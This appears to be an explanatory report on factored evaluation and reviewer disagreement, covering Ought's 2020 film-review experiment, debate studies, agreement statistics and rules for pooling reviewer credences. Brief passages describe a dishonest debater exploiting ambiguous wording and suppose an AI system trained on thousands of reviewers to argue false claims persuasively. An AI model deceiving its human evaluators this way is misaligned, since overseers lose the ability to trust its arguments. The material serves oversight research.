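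Two rules with similar accuracy can also behave very differently. Suppose the team had rejected only the ten trees whose weakest step had a 25th percentile below 25%. It would have accepted 23 of the 24 true claims and 16 of the 25 false ones, so 32 of its verdicts would have been right. The first setting got 33 right, but it accepted only nine true claims and one false one. For the shopkeeper with the lease, the rule that rejected ten trees would approve almost any answer, including most of the wrong ones, while the first setting would reject nearly every answer.

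### Why false claims got through

To find out what had gone wrong, the team read the trees that the 25th-percentile rule had misjudged. It listed nine false acceptances, but the precision and accuracy it reported for the rule match a count of eight. The discrepancy makes little difference, since precision would be 57% with nine instead of 60%.

In eight of the nine trees, reviewers missed that part of the claim had no evidence. Eight trees had steps that were too complicated, and seven had both problems. The claim about the film banned in China is an example, since a reviewer could find the gap only by comparing four subclaims with the exact wording of the root claim. Many other steps required reviewers to judge subtle points of wording or work out how a rebuttal affected the evidence it was meant to undermine.

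Three trees went wrong because a quote meant something different in context. One expert claimed that a film featured "a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes described activists who were "rich kids angry at their parents" and called the film "a movie about slumming brats". Anyone who saw only these quotes might well think of teenagers, but the full review made it clear that the critic was making fun of immature adults in their twenties.

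The team described the general pattern in terms of probability. Let *S* be the false claim, *q* the quote and *t* the full text of the review. P(*S* | *q*) is above 0.6, so a reader who has only the quote should think the claim more likely true than false. But P(*S* | *q*, *t*) is below 0.1, because the rest of the review explains the quote away. The second expert had to do the same in 200 characters, and often couldn't. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough. In other cases the relevant context was scattered throughout the review. For instance, one of the activists was a college graduate, but it was hard to fit enough such hints into one short quote to show that the whole group had left school.

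As a remedy, Ought proposed letting the second expert make claims as well as quote. The expert could then write that the activists were adults, or that none of the four subclaims included what the critic was glad about. A reviewer would find this far easier to use than an isolated quote, but such rebuttals can be false. In the experiment, a reviewer could at least trust that the words of every rebuttal were in the review. A rebuttal in the expert's own words needs evidence that somebody has to check. The team accepted this and suggested that each rebuttal should have its own supporting quotes and its own rebuttal. That would make the trees larger, and large trees had made the Pitchfork game so hard to finish.

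Two of the nine trees had poorly chosen rebuttals. In three of the nine, the team decided on reflection that the root claim was not necessarily false. Dropping those trees could make the score misleadingly high, because the team only looked for doubtful claims among the trees that had gone wrong, and there may have been just as many among the trees that had gone right.

### Why true claims failed

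The same rule rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. In six cases the evidence in the review was ambiguous or indirect, so it was hard to build a convincing tree out of short quotes. The team gave the example of a review that describes how a woman called Ruth looks after an old racist in a nursing home, gets stuck in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and has a plot twist in her book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. A reader of the whole paragraph can tell that the critic likes the film, but no single sentence shows this.

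The team thought larger trees would help by leaving room to discuss such nuances. That may be right, but it isn't obvious how to split an impression that comes from a whole paragraph. An expert could write a subclaim for each incident (for example, that the critic sympathises with Ruth in the traffic jam) and still not convey why the incidents together amount to praise. The simplest solution would be to show one reviewer the entire paragraph, but it was several hundred characters long and the limit was 200.

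Mistakes by the experts played a substantial part in eight of the 12 false rejections. Some experts wrote vague claims or chose quotes that didn't clearly support them. Three trees contained subclaims more specific than they needed to be, which can cause a good argument to be rejected when every step has to pass. Suppose the expert on the lease wrote that the shopkeeper had posted the notice on 3 March by registered mail. If the file showed only that the landlord received it in time, reviewers would rightly fail that step, and the whole answer would fail even though the date and method of posting made no difference to the lease.

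The reviewers were asked whether a claim was likely given the evidence in front of them, so a low credence was the right response to weak evidence, and these cases are not really reviewer errors. A tree can fail because the root claim is false or because somebody argued badly for a true one, and the verdict doesn't distinguish between the two. Recall in this experiment therefore partly measured how well the staff wrote trees. The team suggested having several people review a root claim before anyone built a tree for it, and giving the experts more feedback while they built it.

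In five of the false rejections, the truth of the root claim was ambiguous. Together with the three doubtful claims among the false acceptances, the supposedly correct answer was open to question in eight trees. Each claim was meant to be at least 90% likely to be true or false, but only one person had to think so.

### How far the results apply

The team warned that its results might not hold for other kinds of claims. The expert who wrote each root claim also wrote its tree, and was told to choose a claim that a depth-2 tree would support well. The experts worked for Ought and knew what the experiment was for. Their claims also had to stay close to the text, because a small tree can't support a long chain of inference. An outsider choosing claims about the same reviews without thinking about trees would probably have picked some that were much harder to argue for. The team did note that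 the method's mixed performance suggested the claims weren't especially favorable to it.

The results may also be biased because defending a claim you know to be false takes skill, and the experts had no special training in it. If they defended false claims less well than true ones, the reviewers may have been detecting weak advocacy. A more persuasive opponent, such as an AI system that had practised on thousands of reviewers, might leave fewer weak steps for them to find. The team recommended that future experimenters check for this bias.

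The team also changed the instructions to reviewers slightly during the experiment, in response to feedback, but didn't think this affected the results. This is a smaller problem than the others, but it makes the spread of credences slightly harder to interpret, because reviewers of the same step may have read different instructions.

### What happened afterwards

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the experiment in the Alignment Newsletter in February 2020. He advised against reading too much into the low accuracy of the depth-2 trees, because the problem was plausibly specific to film reviews and people might do better in subjects with clearer answers. There is some support for this in the trees, where figurative language and irony caused several of the errors and eight root claims turned out to be debatable. A question such as whether a letter arrived before a deadline would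 avoid both problems.

Individual steps can be hard to judge even when a question has a clear answer. In the same issue, Shah described debate experiments in which Beth Barnes and colleagues used physics problems with definite answers, and the dishonest debater could still exploit ambiguous words. Shah illustrated this with the false claim that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, based on the subclaims that three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. The three are 2, 3 and 5, and the two are 5 and 7, so the argument counts 5 twice. Reviewers who each saw one subclaim could reasonably accept it. A reviewer who checked the inference would see that three and two make five, and might accept that too.

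Barnes and colleagues dealt with this by letting each debater question an earlier version of the other, which would have to say whether "between" included the 5. In the film-review trees, an expert wrote the argument once, and no reviewer could ask what a word meant.

Ought did not test its proposed improvements with people. It had finished its experiments on factored evaluation at the end of 2019, shortly before it published the results, and then built Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts. In *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), which introduced Elicit that October, the team still counted factored evaluation among the "yet unproven" ways of training AI systems to do better than people. The team wanted Elicit to use a weaker version of the idea, in which users could inspect the components of its reasoning and evaluate some of them, even when they couldn't evaluate the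 entire process.

The researcher Wei Dai later commented on the announcement of the results, Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Dai thought the experiments were not very conclusive. He had expected further ones, and asked what the lack of them implied about whether this approach to AI alignment could work.

Ought gave a partial answer in August 2022, when it took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its staff said that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as designing the method. They had considered splitting reasoning about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts, and when an experiment failed, they couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or the task was a bad test of it. The findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task", and the team doubted they would hold up in real use. Ought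 decided that building a product would show which tasks were worth studying.

By then, Elicit was helping researchers search the scientific literature, and the team had moved from human reviewers to language models. They still split questions into parts, but the parts were much simpler than those in the film-review trees. For example, to find out whether a study was double-blind, they might ask whether the participants knew which group they were in, then whether there was a placebo, and finally whether one paragraph mentioned a placebo. A model can answer that last question with a confidence level and the relevant words from the paragraph. Doing so takes very little interpretation, whereas a reviewer of the film trees might have to decide what a critic was glad about.

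Ought's list of publications, *Updates*, includes no study of factored evaluation with human participants after the 2020 experiment. Its later entries cover Elicit, a tutorial on splitting tasks between language models, and Elicit becoming a separate company. When a forum user asked in 2022 whether anyone outside Elicit was still researching factored cognition, Ought's staff were not sure, but they could name a few interested researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind.

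*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a related experiment in which researchers hired half of New York University's debating team. The debaters argued about a story that the judge had not read, and could show the judge verified quotes from it, much like the experts in the film-review trees. The researchers compared debate with a method called consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser who has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. With either method, a judge who guesses will be right half the time. The comparison tests whether an opponent helps a judge who lacks the full text. It differs from the 2020 experiment because one judge follows the whole exchange, and nobody has to combine verdicts from people who each saw a different piece.

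The cause of the disagreement therefore remained unclear. Ought suspected that participants did not understand the task well enough, and proposed starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. If reviewers still disagreed, the problem would be the instructions or the reviewers. If they agreed, the more likely cause would be the subject of the original task, film criticism, where two careful people can read the same quote and reach different conclusions.

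## Why reviewers disagree about the same check

Ought suspected that its reviewers disagreed because the task was unclear, but that is only one possible cause. The wording of a check may have two meanings, or reviewers may require different amounts of support before they call a claim true. One reviewer may know something the other doesn't, fill a gap in the evidence with a different guess, or make a mistake. Better instructions help with only some of these causes, so it helps to know which one led to a disagreement.

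### Where disagreement comes from

Linguists have long asked people whether one sentence follows from another. This task, called natural language inference, closely resembles a statement check. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) sorts the causes of disagreement on this task. In one example, a speaker complains that a venue isn't large enough and that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". Three out of five people thought it followed that the venue doesn't hold many people, while the other two thought the opposite followed. Forty thousand is a lot of people, but it may not be many for a stadium, and the task doesn't specify which comparison to use.

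Criteria for judging a whole text can be just as ambiguous. Li and Ng (2024), in *ICLE++*, had two trained undergraduates grade each of 1,006 student essays on ten criteria, from 1 to 4 in half points. On most criteria, the two scores were more than half a point apart for 6% to 12% of the essays, but this rose to 19% for how well the essay kept to its topic and 21% for how clear its thesis was. When Li and Ng asked why, they found that the graders had read the criteria differently. One essay topic was "The prison system is outdated. We should not punish criminals." Some graders gave a high score to an essay that discussed either sentence, while others wanted both. They also disagreed about whether a thesis can be clear if the essay never states it. The lease check "Is the notice valid?" has the same problem, since one reviewer may look for a notice that follows the clause to the letter and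 another for a notice that a court would uphold.

Reviewers can also understand a check the same way but set different thresholds. In another of Jiang and de Marneffe's examples, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. Of 100 people, 63 thought it followed that Sir James finds it absurd, and 35 thought the text left this open. Presumably both groups knew that a nod usually means agreement, but disagreed about whether that was enough to draw the conclusion.

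Evidence from medicine suggests that correcting for how strict or lenient each reviewer generally is would do little to reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who had marked AI answers to health questions against yes/no criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Differences in general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variance in their marks, and removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual marking habits lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The same physician could be strict on one case and lenient on the next, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criterion did much to predict when physicians would disagree.

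Background knowledge is harder to study. One of Jiang and de Marneffe's texts mentions a building that Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, put up for her father, who was the Mughal prime minister. When 100 people judged whether it followed that Jahangir was the prime minister, 24 thought it did, 45 thought the text left it open and 31 thought the text ruled it out. Jiang and de Marneffe attribute the split to the instructions, which didn't explain whether to assume that both sentences were about the same prime minister, though anyone who knows that Jahangir was the emperor will reject the claim. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less when they judged cases within their specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had received, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

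There is better evidence that missing information causes disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled the HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The physicians marking the answers disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Apparently, they found it harder to agree on answers to an unclear question than on answers to an open medical one. Even so, the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

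A reviewer who sees only one part of an answer has more gaps to fill than these physicians did. Suppose the file for the lease contains a letter dated 3 March but no proof of posting. One reviewer may assume the shopkeeper posted it that day, another may allow a week for delay, and a third may refuse to guess.

Finally, people make careless mistakes. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had fifteen people rate AI answers in Korean from 1 to 5, with two people rating each answer. The two scores differed by at most one point for 84% of answers and by more than two points for 8%. Many of these large gaps came from raters who rushed through several answers and gave them all the same score, or who spent over 1,000 seconds on one answer, which suggests they were distracted.

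Reviewers also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies at two times. In one group of borderline cases, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the unexplained disagreement comes from this kind of inconsistency.

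### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually measure disagreement between reviewers' scores by the *standard deviation*, which is roughly the typical distance between a score and the average. For scores of 60, 70 and 80, it is about 8 points.

When reviewers choose between labels, the simplest measure is the share of pairs of reviewers who chose the same one. But two people who answer a yes/no check by tossing coins will agree half the time. *Randolph's kappa* corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that random choice scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

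κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of pairs that agree and k is the number of options. If pairs of reviewers agree on 88% of yes/no checks, kappa is (0.88 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.76.

Other versions, such as Cohen's kappa for two reviewers and Fleiss' kappa for more, replace 1/k with the agreement expected by luck given how often the reviewers used each label. The choice makes a big difference when nearly everything passes. Suppose three reviewers don't read the answers, and each fails a random 3% of them. Any two will agree on about 94% of the answers, so Randolph's kappa is 0.88, which looks excellent. Fleiss' kappa is 0, because reviewers who pass 97% of answers would agree that often by luck.

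None of these measures shows whether the reviewers are right. Another of Jiang and de Marneffe's examples comes from a text that gives the share of empty beds at a hospital company. The claim to check is that 58% of the beds are empty, with "said the report" added. The text mentions no report, so the claim goes beyond the evidence, yet 97 out of 100 people accepted it. If the check were meant to confirm where the figure came from, almost all the reviewers would be wrong.

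Agreement can also change while accuracy stays nearly the same. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in summaries of stories and asked reviewers to find them. When the reviewers also got highlights of the relevant passages in the story, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) fell from 0.71 to about 0.64, while their accuracy went from 93% to 92%.

### Judging clauses instead of whole summaries

In their main experiment, Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of judging the same 120 summaries, with three reviewers for each. For summaries of science-fiction stories, the standard deviation between reviewers was 18.5 points out of 100 when they rated the whole summary, and 6.8 when they marked each clause and the researchers averaged the marks. The standard deviation also fell from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical papers, and from 11.7 to 9.3 for a set in which the AI models couldn't copy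 long phrases from the paper.

Scores averaged over clauses can vary less between reviewers than ratings of whole summaries, even if the reviewers agree no more about the clauses. Different people did the two kinds of rating, so part of the difference may come from the people. More importantly, averages vary less than single judgments, whatever the reviewers think of each clause. If reviewers passed each clause of a 30-clause summary with a probability of 75%, without reading it, the standard deviation of their scores would be the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 30, or about 8 points out of 100. Their random marks would mostly cancel out, so their scores would be similar without any agreement about the clauses. In the real experiment, the average standard deviation across the three sets of summaries was 7.8 points.

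Another result fits this explanation. When Krishna and colleagues kept only half of each reviewer's marks, the standard deviation rose by 30% to 40%. If the reviewers' errors were independent, halving the marks should multiply it by the square root of two, an increase of about 41%. The comparison is rough because each reviewer had a different random half, which caused some of the increase.

All three reviewers gave the same mark to 82% of the individual clauses in the story summaries and 74% of those in the biomedical ones, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Randolph's kappa was 0.76 and 0.65, respectively. There is no equivalent figure for the whole-summary ratings, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 18.5 to 6.8 points came from better agreement and how much from averaging.

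Reviewers can also agree on a total score while disagreeing on its parts. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports how closely people agreed when they scored students' answers to economics tasks. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.17 for the argumentation criterion and 0.30 for the coherence criterion, but 0.65 for the total score.

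Good agreement on a total is enough for ranking summaries or students, but not when failing one check can fail the whole answer, as with the lease. If reviewers were unanimous on each of the four lease checks as often as the reviewers of the story summaries were, and independently for each check, they would be unanimous on all four only 45% of the time.

### Judging sentences instead of whole medical answers

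*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging small units also helps with medical advice. The team took 100 questions that real patients had asked on a health app and collected three answers to each, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. They hired six physicians to judge the 300 answers, with three physicians judging each answer. In one format, the physicians rated the whole answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated the risks. In the other, they saw the whole answer with one sentence highlighted and rated that sentence, for up to six random sentences per answer. Each physician judged the same answers in both formats at different times, so the comparison between formats doesn't depend on who the reviewers were.

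The table shows Randolph's kappa. The sentence format has two figures because Bologna and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. They compared physicians' ratings of single sentences, and they also turned each physician's sentence ratings into a pass or fail for the answer and compared those results.

| | Whole answer | One sentence at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
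| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

A reviewer can often check a medical fact by reading the sentence that contains it, but relevance depends on the question and the rest of the answer. One physician found the highlighted sentences "kind of tricky" for this reason. Risk communication was hard to judge in both formats, probably because a reviewer has to think of what the answer should have mentioned.

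Judging sentences took almost twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. The researchers could save most of the extra time by using only three sentences per answer, since those ratings correlated above 0.8 with ratings from all six.

The formats also ranked the accuracy of the three sources differently. The physicians' answers scored lowest for correctness (0.78) when reviewers judged whole answers and highest (0.99) when they judged single sentences. GPT-4's score rose from 0.92 to 0.98, and Llama's stayed at 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the whole-answer format was unfair to the physicians, who wrote shorter answers, because reviewers mistook length for quality. Alternatively, reviewers who saw the whole answer may have marked the physicians down for leaving things out, which they couldn't do when rating one sentence. The study's definition of correctness doesn't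 cover omissions, which favours the first explanation, but the reviewers may not have kept to the definition. The study had no independent answer key to settle the question.

The high scores also make the agreement on correctness less impressive. The three sources averaged 0.97 in the sentence format. If roughly that share of judgments were passes, Randolph's kappa would be close to 0.88 even if the physicians had never objected to the same answers, as in the example of the reviewers who fail 3% at random. Fleiss' kappa would correct for the high pass rate, but it can understate agreement, because a few splits can push it close to zero when failures are very rare.

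In both studies, reviewers judged a small unit but could see everything around it. Krishna and colleagues' reviewers had the full summary and the full story. Asked whether the highlighted passages would have been enough, three of five reviewers said no and two said sometimes. By contrast, Ought's reviewers in 2020 had only the text for their own step. The two later studies therefore support asking about one small thing at a time, but they are not evidence that reviewers agree more when they can't see the rest.

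### How well people agree on rubric criteria

Some recent studies report very good agreement on single criteria. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, two people made 200 yes/no judgments about whether an AI answer met a criterion. They agreed on 94.5%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten people with PhD-level training judged whether AI-written research reports met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Over 3,695 judgments, their kappa was 0.84.

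The HealthBench physicians agreed much less. They passed 77% of the answers and split in 22.5% of cases, which gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.4. They split most often (30%) on criteria about whether an answer had sought enough context, and least often (19%) on criteria about hedging. Phrasing a check as a yes/no question doesn't ensure agreement. Deciding whether an AI system should have asked a patient another question takes more judgment than marking an exam against a scheme written for a known correct answer.

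Agreement on whole reports tends to be lower. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons in which three experts each chose the better of two reports. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43. Kappa was higher for law (0.50) and for science and technology (0.48) than for the arts (0.35). This supports Rohin Shah's suggestion that the 2020 reviewers might have done better in a subject with clearer answers than film criticism. But the difference is modest, and even the law experts were far from unanimous.

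### Making checks clearer

The usual remedy is a *codebook*, a document that defines each criterion and gives examples. There is good evidence that codebooks help. In *ReportLogic* (2026), three trained experts compared pairs of research reports for the quality of their logic. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.37 with no criteria, 0.67 with general definitions of eight aspects of logic, and 0.71 when they also had questions and examples written for the particular reports. Most of the gain came from the general definitions, which take much less work because they only have to be written once. Agreement on whether a report contradicts itself stayed low, at 0.35 with the general definitions and 0.42 with the questions and examples added. Reviewers have to compare distant parts of a report to find a contradiction, and a definition doesn't make that easier.

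A codebook brings reviewers closer to the view of the person who wrote it, which helps only if that view is right. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced reviewers chose the better of two answers in 100 cases. They were right 92% of the time with criteria written by people, but only 61% of the time with criteria written by an AI model. Guessing would be right about half the time. With a bad criterion for the lease, such as "the letter mentions the break clause", reviewers might all agree to pass an invalid notice.

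Giving reviewers fewer answer options can also reduce disagreement. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement between people and AI judges was about 20 percentage points higher with a yes or no than with a third option for partial credit. Some of that gain is due to chance, because someone who guesses will match another person more often with two options than with three. People who use finer scales need more guidance. Between 31% and 40% of the scores in Li and Ng's study differed by exactly half a point, often because some graders gave an essay the nearest score while others held it to the full description of the higher one. The graders thought that more examples and a description of every half point would have helped.

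A pilot can reveal such problems before the main review starts. Bologna and colleagues ran two, in which physicians had to explain any large disagreements. Li and Ng had over 30 applicants mark sample essays, hired the six whose scores were closest to the expected ones, then went through their mistakes with them. Krishna and colleagues gave candidates summaries with planted errors. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk were right 62% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.15 among the crowdworkers and 0.71 among the freelancers.

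Choosing reviewers by testing them on planted errors is safer than choosing those who agree with each other or with the researchers, because selecting for agreement can exclude someone who dissents for a good reason. The checks can also be tested. For *CompareDR* (2026), three people decided whether to keep, revise or remove each criterion before anyone used it. They were unanimous in 93% of decisions, so the criteria in the other 7% were the doubtful ones to look at again.

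Adjudication means settling each disagreement after the judging. In *DRBench Pro*, a third person reread the relevant passages and decided. Li and Ng instead had the graders discuss their differences, which produced rules for later essays, such as giving a high score to a clear but unstated thesis. Discussion seems more useful for improving checks, because a third opinion may settle a case without showing why the first two differed. Neither study tested whether the final labels were more accurate. Reviewers in factored evaluation are supposed to work independently, so they should record their judgments before they talk, and discuss only what the check means.

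Reasons are easier to discuss if reviewers write them down at the time. Son and colleagues made raters justify every score to discourage carelessness, yet one answer in twelve still received scores more than two points apart. Written reasons are more useful for diagnosing disagreement than for preventing it. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a way to separate errors from legitimate differences. Four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, and explained each label in a sentence. They then judged whether each explanation, including their own, was valid. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports that this second round came two months later and that the annotators didn't know who had written what. If somebody rejects their own earlier explanation, the label was probably a slip. If others accept an explanation for a label they didn't choose, the pair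 probably has two reasonable readings. Ought's reviewers also wrote an explanation with every credence, so the same procedure could have been used on the film reviews.

### Disagreement that is worth keeping

All these remedies treat disagreement as a fault. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that some of it shows that a text has several valid interpretations, and that researchers should record these instead of choosing one. In the stadium example, a majority vote would produce the verdict that the venue doesn't hold many people. It would be more accurate to report that the answer depends on what counts as many.

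Disagreement can also identify borderline cases. The HealthBench physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over those in between. This is partly because Borgohain and Mariathas measured the quality of an answer by how many physicians passed it. A much weaker pattern remained when they left out the judgments on the case being analyzed. Son and colleagues excluded every answer whose two scores were more than a point apart, which removes careless ratings but may also remove the answers that are hardest to judge.

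The lease example shows which disagreements to keep. Suppose the two reviewers who thought the break clause covers the shopkeeper put that at 90%, and the third, who relied on the definition of "the Tenant", put it at 10%. The first step is to show the other two the definition and ask them again. If they change their minds, the disagreement came from missing context and needn't be kept. If they still read the clause differently, the wording of the lease may be open to dispute, and the shopkeeper should hear about that before moving out. Averaging the answers to 63% would hide the dispute, because three mildly confident reviewers would produce the same figure.

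## How pooling and combination rules change the verdict

When reviewers disagree about several checks, the aggregation rule can decide whether the shopkeeper hears yes or no. Suppose everyone agrees that the lease has a break clause, that the shop is empty and that no sublease remains. The other three requirements are that the clause covers the shopkeeper, the notice arrived in time, and the rent is up to date. The table shows three reviewers' credences for each of these as decimals, and the lower rows pool the credences for each requirement in four different ways.

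| | Clause covers the shopkeeper | Notice arrived in time | Rent is up to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reviewer B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Reviewer C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 25th percentile | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Lowest | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each reviewer doubts a different requirement, and the verdict on their nine credences depends on how they are pooled and combined. If every check must score above 0.5, the answer is accepted using the medians, which are all well above 0.5, but rejected using the lowest credences. Averaging the three means gives 0.67, which leads to acceptance, while multiplying them gives 0.30, which leads to rejection.

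### Pooling the credences for one check

The mean reflects how strongly each reviewer objects. Reviewer C's 0.3 lowers the result for the break clause from 0.9 to 0.70. But a single doubter can't block a check under this rule. If C had been certain that the clause didn't cover the shopkeeper and given 0, the mean would still have been 0.60.

The median is the middle credence, so it stays at 0.9 whether C gives 0.3 or 0. This limits the effect of a careless reviewer, but also of one who has found a real problem. A majority vote has much the same effect and uses less information. With an odd number of reviewers, the median is above 0.5 exactly when more than half of them give more than 0.5, so the two rules always give the same result. The median produces a number that a combination rule can use, while a vote also works with yes/no judgments.

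These rules work well if most reviewers are right and their mistakes go in both directions, but badly if most make the same mistake. In the film-review experiment, for example, the average credence was above 50% for most of the false claims. Using a low percentile of the reviewers' credences is safer when most of them share a mistake.

With few reviewers, however, the result can depend on how the percentile is calculated. The 25th percentiles in the table come from the method Ought used, which takes a point between two neighbouring credences if necessary. For the rent, that point is 0.55, halfway between 0.3 and 0.8, so the check passes. Another common method always uses one of the actual credences, in this case 0.3, so the check would fail.

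As in the 2020 experiment, a very low percentile lets one doubter fail a check, so the rule gets stricter as more people judge the check. Suppose the check is sound, but each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly giving it a very low credence. The chance that at least one does so is 34% with four reviewers and 72% with twelve. Under a 25th-percentile rule, it takes two mistakes among four reviewers to fail the check, or four among twelve, if the mistaken reviewers give 0.1 and the others all give 0.8. The chance of a false rejection then falls from 5% with four reviewers to 3% with twelve.

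The same arithmetic can also support using the lowest credence. If the check has a subtle flaw that only one reviewer in ten would notice, four reviewers have a 34% chance of finding it and twelve have a 72% chance. Using the lowest credence therefore makes sense if a lone objection is more likely to be correct than mistaken. The reviewers' written explanations can help show which it is.

### Combining the results of the checks

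The next table combines the pooled results. A figure above 0.5 leads to acceptance.

| Pooled by | Weakest check | Product of the checks | Average of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.63, accept | 0.30, reject | 0.67, accept |
| Median | 0.80, accept | 0.58, accept | 0.83, accept |
| 25th percentile | 0.55, accept | 0.18, reject | 0.57, accept |
| Lowest | 0.30, reject | 0.03, reject | 0.30, reject |

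An all-must-pass rule gives the same verdict as judging the answer by its weakest check, provided every check has the same threshold. The weakest-check version also gives a score for ranking answers. Both versions assume that the conclusion needs every part, which is true of the lease. But they ignore how doubts add up. Three checks at 0.51 all pass a threshold of 0.5, but if the requirements are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 13%.

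Multiplying the credences makes doubts accumulate across checks. The product estimates the probability that every requirement holds, assuming the requirements are independent and the credences are accurate. It also shrinks with each added check, so a threshold that suits three checks would be far too strict for thirty.

An average lets success on one part make up for failure on another, so it suits a summary but not the lease, where one failed requirement defeats the conclusion. Weighting the parts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since enough minor successes can still outweigh a major failure.

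Some checks matter only if others pass. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises the ordinary weighted sum for ignoring these dependencies. With that sum, an answer about the lease would earn credit for counting the days of notice correctly even if the shopkeeper had no right to give notice.

Another option is to accept an answer if at most *k* checks fail. This can make sense if the claim could still be true despite a few errors, as a claim about most papers could, or if the checks are so unreliable that one failure is probably the reviewer's mistake. The lease answer would be wrong if any check correctly failed, so only unreliable checks could justify accepting it after a failure. In that case it would be better to have somebody look at the failed check again.

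A rule can also combine mandatory criteria with a weighted score. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing banking work, an agent that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it met. For the lease, the legal requirements could be mandatory, and the weighted score could include things like whether the answer explained the deadline clearly.

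### How likely it is that every requirement holds

Multiplying probabilities is only one way to estimate the chance that several uncertain things are all true. Suppose the landlord received a single envelope containing either the notice or the last rent cheque, but not both. If the two are equally likely, each has a 0.5 probability of having arrived. Multiplying these gives 0.25, but the chance that both arrived is zero.

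Without knowing how the requirements are related, one can still calculate limits. For *n* requirements with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*:

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *pₙ* − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *pₙ*)

The upper limit holds because a set of requirements can't be more likely to hold than its least likely member. The lower limit holds because the chance that at least one requirement fails can't exceed the sum of their individual chances of failing. It equals that sum when no two requirements ever fail together.

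In the lease example, the mean credences leave doubts of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, which add up to 1, so the chance that all three requirements hold could be anything from 0 to 0.63. The product, 0.30, is near the middle of that range and is right only if the requirements are independent. A well-organised tenant might be more likely both to pay rent on time and to send the notice on time, which would make the true figure higher than the product. Reviewers can also share a mistake about the evidence, and the limits don't correct for this because they are calculated from the reviewers' credences.

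The calculation changes when one of the checks is an inference check. In the film-review experiment, the reviewer of the root claim assumed that all the subclaims were true, so the reviewer's credence is a conditional probability. It can be multiplied by the chance that all the subclaims are true without assuming independence. If the three requirements have a joint probability of 0.30, and a reviewer is 90% sure that together they end the lease, then the chance that the lease ends is at least 0.27. It could be higher because the lease could also end for another reason, such as an agreement with the landlord.

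### What happens when the list gets longer

When an answer must pass every check, each extra check gives a good answer another chance to fail. If ten independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good answers pass them all. The figure is 81% for four checks and would be 17% for 34, the average number of criteria in the *Mind2Web 2* rubrics. For 90% of good answers to pass all ten checks, each check could wrongly fail only about 1% of them.

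*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with AI judges on RAGTruth, a set of AI answers and summaries in which people had marked statements that the sources didn't support. When an answer had to pass every check, an AI judge accepted 77.5% of the faithful answers with three general checks but only 41.2% with ten. The share of unfaithful answers it caught rose only from 92.5% to 95.0%. Several of the extra checks ruled out the kind of light inference that the human annotators had allowed. When the judge read the same ten checks as a single paragraph and gave one overall verdict, it accepted 75% of the faithful answers, presumably because one borderline inference no longer caused the whole answer to fail.

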